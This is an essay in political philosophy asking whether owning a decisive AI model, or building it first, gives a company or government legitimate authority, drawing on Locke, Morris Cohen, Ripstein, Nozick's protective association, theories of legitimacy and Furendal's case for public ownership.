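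Locke added that even if the hungry man submitted, the owner's authority would come from the man's consent, not from owning the land, and would extend only as far as that consent. If being able to save someone's life were enough to create authority, knowing how to swim would create it as much as owning all the land in the world.

These replies don't fully fit together. A promise made at knifepoint isn't binding, so if withholding food is like holding a dagger, the hungry man's consent shouldn't give the owner any authority. Locke may have treated the consent as valid only for the sake of argument. On either reading, owning the land doesn't give authority by itself.

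Locke's argument applies easily to some uses of AI. Suppose a company's model designs the only treatment for a deadly epidemic, and the company will supply it to a poor country only if the company can write the country's tax laws. On Locke's view, the country's need gives the company no right to govern it. But the duty to share that Locke describes covers only extreme want. A law firm that will lose its clients unless it rents the best model isn't in extreme want, so his argument doesn't protect it from harsh terms.

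### Is keeping people out a way of ruling them?

Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Morris Cohen, an American philosopher of law (not the G. A. Cohen who criticised Nozick), argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that *dominium* always brings some *imperium* with it. The law doesn't guarantee that an owner can use his land, but it helps him keep others off it. If a neighbour needs the land to live, the owner has a "limited but real" power to make that neighbour do what the owner wants.

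Morris Cohen thought money hid the similarity between modern landlords and feudal lords. A feudal tenant served his lord directly, while a modern tenant works for somebody else and pays rent, which the landlord uses to buy other people's services. Cohen also compared large owners to tax collectors. If a court lets a gas company earn 6% on an investment of $100 million, households that need gas must give its owners $6 million a year. Similarly, if every law firm needed a particular model, the developer's prices would work like a tax on legal services, and its terms of use would work like regulations.

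Morris Cohen didn't think this was an argument against private property, since some compulsion may be necessary for civilised life. He concluded that people should judge property law as they would any form of government, and that large owners have public duties. The owner of a block of flats, for example, must light the halls and provide fire escapes, which in effect makes him a public official. Cohen also wrote about first occupancy, arguing that even if the first finder of a thing should have it, it doesn't follow that he may use it arbitrarily.

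In an article with the same main title, *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein (2017) objects that Morris Cohen confused affecting people with wronging them. If a woman refuses to lend a stranger her umbrella, he gets wet, but she hasn't wronged him, because she has only left him as he was. Ripstein argues that an owner can tell others to keep off for any reason or none, but can't tell them what to do with their own time and belongings. A state can, for example by making people pay taxes and shovel snow off the pavement, but it may act only for public purposes. An official is therefore corrupt if he uses his office for private ends, as an owner is free to do with her house.

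Ripstein's distinction is real, but the power of large owners still matters. Jennifer, the factory owner in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, can't order her workers to move to another city. If she moves the region's only factory there, however, many of them will have to follow. Ripstein would say she has wronged nobody, though he also accepts that a state may restrict property for public purposes, such as by forbidding discrimination or making railways and other carriers serve all customers. So he and Morris Cohen could both accept a law that made a dominant developer sell to its competitors on equal terms.

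Owners also need the state. *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience* agrees with Morris Cohen that property and government are both forms of power over people, but points out that owners want the state to be strong against strangers and restrained in dealings with their neighbours. An AI developer wants the police to pursue anyone who steals its weights and the courts to enforce its contracts, so it can't easily claim that its power is purely private.

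### If every step was voluntary

An owner's best defence is that nobody was forced into anything. Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he treated these rights as limits on how people may pursue their goals, however good the goals are. In his view, each person has only one life, so it is wrong to sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. A developer could say that taking its model away merely because the model makes it powerful would sacrifice its owners for the benefit of others.

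Nozick's best-known example is about Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star. A million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to see him play, and he ends the season with $250,000 more than he had. Nozick asked how the distribution of money could have become unfair if it was fair before. The fans chose to pay, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had. Similarly, if 100 million customers each pay a developer $20 a month, it takes in $24 billion a year. It might use the money to build a model that no government can match, without having cheated or threatened anyone.

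G. A. Cohen replied that the people who stayed at home do have something at stake, because what they can do with their own holdings depends partly on how much other people have. One rich basketball player has only a tiny effect on them, but an AI developer could have an enormous one. For example, a country's army might no longer be able to defend it, even if its citizens never bought anything from the developer.

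The customers agreed only to pay $20 for help with their letters, and none of them agreed to make the company stronger than their government. The developer could answer that buyers rarely agree to the wider results of what they buy. People who prefer one bakery never agreed that the other should close, and its closing wrongs nobody. That answer works for bakeries because a baker who outsells his rival still can't give orders to the town, but a company stronger than the government could.

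Even if the defence works, it justifies only how the developer got its power. A boxer who trains honestly wrongs nobody by becoming strong, but he still may not hit people in the street. To justify ruling, the developer would have to show that it also has a right to use its power on other people.

### Nozick's protection company

Nozick came close to offering such an argument. Some libertarians are anarchists, who think that every state violates people's rights. To answer them, he described how a state could grow out of a business:

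1. In a place with no government, everyone may defend their own rights and punish people who violate them. Doing this alone is dangerous, so people pay companies to do it for them.
2. The companies' clients get into disputes. If one company usually wins, clients of the others switch to it. If two are evenly matched, they agree to accept a common judge. Essential Scholars (2023) notes that mergers violate no rights either, since membership is voluntary. One company or network ends up dominating the area, and Nozick calls it the dominant protective association.
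3. A few independents never join, and still enforce their own rights. The company forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It now has the final say over the use of force, but protects only those who pay. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state, as *Minimal State* explains.
4. The ban leaves the independents less able to protect themselves, so the company owes them compensation. It pays by protecting them too, and thereby becomes a minimal state.

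The compensation follows a general principle. If people forbid someone, for their own safety, to do a risky thing that plays an important part in most people's lives, they must make up for the disadvantage this causes him. Nozick's example was a man with epilepsy. Others may forbid him to drive, but they should help him get around, for instance by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

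Nozick thought the company could charge independents for protection. Say a year's protection costs $100, and a poor independent used to spend $30 a year on guarding himself. If paying the other $70 would leave him badly off, the company should offer him protection for $30. An independent who can easily afford the full $100 may have to pay it.

The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist, mocked this story in a chapter republished as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Real states have much bloodier histories. But the third step is awkward even in a hypothetical history, because the company decides for itself whose methods are unreliable. The independents may think the company's methods are unreliable, and they have as much right to resist them. Nozick accepted this, holding that the company has no special right, only the strength to act on a right that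 everyone has. So the company's judgement prevails because it is stronger, which is uncomfortable for a theory meant to show that the state is more than the strongest gang.

### Could an AI developer grow into a state?

An AI developer's growth resembles the first half of Nozick's story. Customers join voluntarily, a leading product attracts more of them, and weaker firms merge or close. But the protection company's clients, who each already had a right to defend themselves, hired it to use force on their behalf, whereas someone who subscribes to a chatbot hasn't asked the developer to enforce anything. A developer that came to dominate its market this way would have no authority over its customers beyond the terms they accepted.

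Nozick's argument fits better if the developer starts to protect people from other people's AI. Suppose the developer believes a rival is about to train a system nobody could control, and it can shut down the rival's computers remotely. If the danger is serious enough, Nozick's theory might let anyone stop the training, including a competitor. Whether the developer owes compensation would then depend on whether the rival is more like the driver or the man with the revolver. If building AI has become a normal part of business, the developer would owe the rival compensation, perhaps access to a safe model at a reduced price, but it would owe nothing if the project was reckless.

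The developer would also profit if the competitor it was judging failed. It could hardly object if that competitor applied the same reasoning to the developer's training runs.

If a developer met all of Nozick's conditions, it would still have only the authority of a minimal state. It could protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but it couldn't choose which industries survive or tell people what to read. Nozick would require it to compensate people whom it forbids to do something, but not people whom it outcompetes, so most of those who lose from AI would get no compensation.

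### Who may use a decisive model?

A company might have an unreleased model that can break into almost any computer system, including military ones. Its own government might want exclusive use of the model, while a hostile government offers more money and fifty other countries fear an attack from either one. If the model is simply the company's property, the company may choose its customer, as a painter may choose who gets her painting.

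Theories of legitimate authority require much more than ownership. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) combines several of them to assess whether an AI system could ever rightly govern. Philosophers developed most of the conditions in these theories for human rulers, so it seems reasonable to apply them to the company too.

The most familiar condition is consent. The company's customers accepted its terms, but the people of the fifty countries did not. Rawls set a condition that is easier to satisfy. He considered political power legitimate when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The company fails this condition too, because no constitution gives it the task of deciding who can attack whom.

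The company might answer that it understands the model better than anyone. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Joseph Raz is more favourable to experts. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Hospitals might well accept the company's instructions about which security flaws to repair first. But Rost points out that, for Raz, people must still be able to judge the authority's performance. A company deciding for the first time who gets a new kind of weapon has no record to judge.

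A fair procedure would help. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Here, that would presumably mean a published rule for all applicants, a hearing for countries at risk, and a judge with no money at stake.

The company should also be accountable for its choice. Rost divides accountability into three parts, following Mark Bovens, who studies public administration. The company would have to show how it decided, defend the decision before a body entitled to question it, and face a penalty if it decided badly. Its shareholders can dismiss the directors, but they may be happy with the hostile government's offer.

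Good intentions wouldn't be enough because, as Philip Pettit argues, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. A company that turned down every aggressor would still leave the fifty countries depending on its goodwill, and its next chief executive might be less scrupulous. The countries need a way to contest the company's decision before a body that can reverse it.

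These conditions don't require a vote on every sale. People generally accept important decisions by unelected courts and central banks because a legislature defines their task and can review or change it. A legislature could similarly let an agency decide who gets the model, after hearing the company and its critics, with a right of appeal. Governments already treat missiles roughly this way. The manufacturer owns them but needs a licence to sell them abroad. Such an agency would give the company's own country a legitimate procedure, but the fifty other countries have no vote there, so they would also need a treaty or an international body.

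All of this takes time that the company may not have. If attackers are about to discover the same flaws, the company could be right to send repairs to hospitals and power stations at once and refuse both governments. Someone who pulls a child out of a river needs nobody's permission, but the rescue doesn't give them a right to control the river. The company could act first and submit to review afterwards.

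What the company does with the model also matters. If it refuses both governments, it is only keeping others away from its property, which Ripstein thinks owners may do. If it sells the model to a government that plans an attack, it takes part in the attack. If it threatens countries with the model itself, it is trying to rule them, and owning the weights doesn't justify that any more than owning a pistol justifies robbery.

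Rost also worries that very capable AI could undermine accountability, contestation and shutdown, which all depend on overseers who can tell what is going on. If a regulator has to rely on the company's own model to explain the company's decision, all three checks could fail together. A government that relied on the model would have the same problem.

### Is power the best reason for public ownership?

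Furendal concludes that protecting democracy may require changing who owns powerful AI companies. A government could tax the people AI makes very rich and regulate harmful products, but a sufficiently powerful company can weaken both remedies. It can lobby against laws, or promise jobs to whichever country taxes it least. Some policies then become so costly that politicians stop considering them.

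He also cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing businesses. Dahl's argument applies to a shoe factory as much as to OpenAI. The argument about power gives a better reason for treating AI developers differently, because it applies only to companies that can resist the laws meant to control them.

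Furendal mentions several forms public ownership could take: a large public research project, publicly provided models at a fixed price, funds that hold company shares for citizens, and nationalisation. Not all of these would give the public control. He notes that some technology founders keep a majority of votes through special shares, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. If a founder holds 13 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the other 87 shares have one vote each, the founder has 130 of 217 votes, or 60%. A citizens' fund that bought 20 of the ordinary shares would get a fifth of the dividends but only 9% of the votes.

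Furendal considers the objection that public ownership would slow innovation. He replies that private research already depends on publicly funded science, and that many engineers care about interesting problems as well as pay. He adds that voters should decide how fast the technology develops, and might choose to go quickly. He also mentions the view that it is wasteful for several companies to build models of roughly equal quality. But this duplication helps stop any one company from becoming as powerful as he fears.

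One objection is that AI companies left the data for others to use. Furendal replies that they took it at a uniquely good moment, before AI-generated text began to spoil the supply. The argument from power doesn't depend on this reply, because it would apply equally to a company that had written all its training data itself.

Furendal admits that a small political elite could abuse public ownership where the state isn't democratic. Nationalising the American companies would also leave most of the world without a say. A company strong enough to defeat regulation could probably defeat nationalisation too, so a government would have to act early, when the danger is still hard to prove. A government that relies on a developer's profits also has a reason to regulate it gently. Breaking up the largest companies would avoid that conflict of interest, but the companies could lobby against a breakup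 as they do against other laws.

### Would a government have a better claim?

A government that built a decisive AI model before any company did couldn't justify ruling with it by having got there first. On Kant's theory, a first taker's right is provisional until a shared law confirms it, and no shared law yet binds all the world's states. That government would be in much the same position toward people in other countries as a foreign company with such a model.

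A government may have a better claim over its own citizens, but for reasons other than ownership. Ripstein argues that state power needs a special justification because people don't choose which state they grow up in or which of its laws apply to them. The state must solve a moral problem that would otherwise persist, such as each person enforcing their own opinion of their rights, and it must do so on behalf of everyone. A government that takes control of a model to stop an attack on its power grid might meet both conditions. If the ruling party then uses the model to read its opponents' messages, it acts for private purposes, even if it calls the model public property.

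Morris Cohen thought the choice between business and government should depend on which organisation and motive can best do the work. He guessed that politicians owe their jobs more to speaking well and being likeable than to competence, and that officials care too much about uniform procedure. But owners rarely meet the people their decisions affect. He also told a story about a Shah of Persia who was surprised that the king of England couldn't behead his courtiers at will, but began to see the advantage when he heard that the king had less reason to fear for his own life. A government or company with a decisive model might likewise be safer if it accepted limits, because rivals who fear it have more reason to sabotage it.

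A government with powerful AI is dangerous in a way that a company usually isn't, because it already has an army and police force. Until now, even dictators have needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If AI systems carried out the orders instead, fewer people could refuse.

### One project or several?

A single national or international project to build the most powerful AI could avoid a race. Its managers could set one safety standard and wouldn't have to cut corners to beat a competitor. But if the project succeeded, everyone else would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. People behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation, and the project's leaders might need it much less. The project would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

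An international coalition would give more people a say than a project run by one country, but governments could agree to it without the approval of their citizens, who might hear about it only after the important decisions had been made. Several competing projects would give customers and governments alternatives, unless the projects agreed among themselves on whom to serve. Competition would also give the projects more reason to rush.

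A compromise would be for one project to train the models and license them to many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers could choose their supplier, but all the suppliers would depend on the same licensor. If the project could cancel a company's licence for criticising it, competition between suppliers would do little to limit the project's power. The companies would need equal terms and a right to appeal to a court that the project doesn't control.
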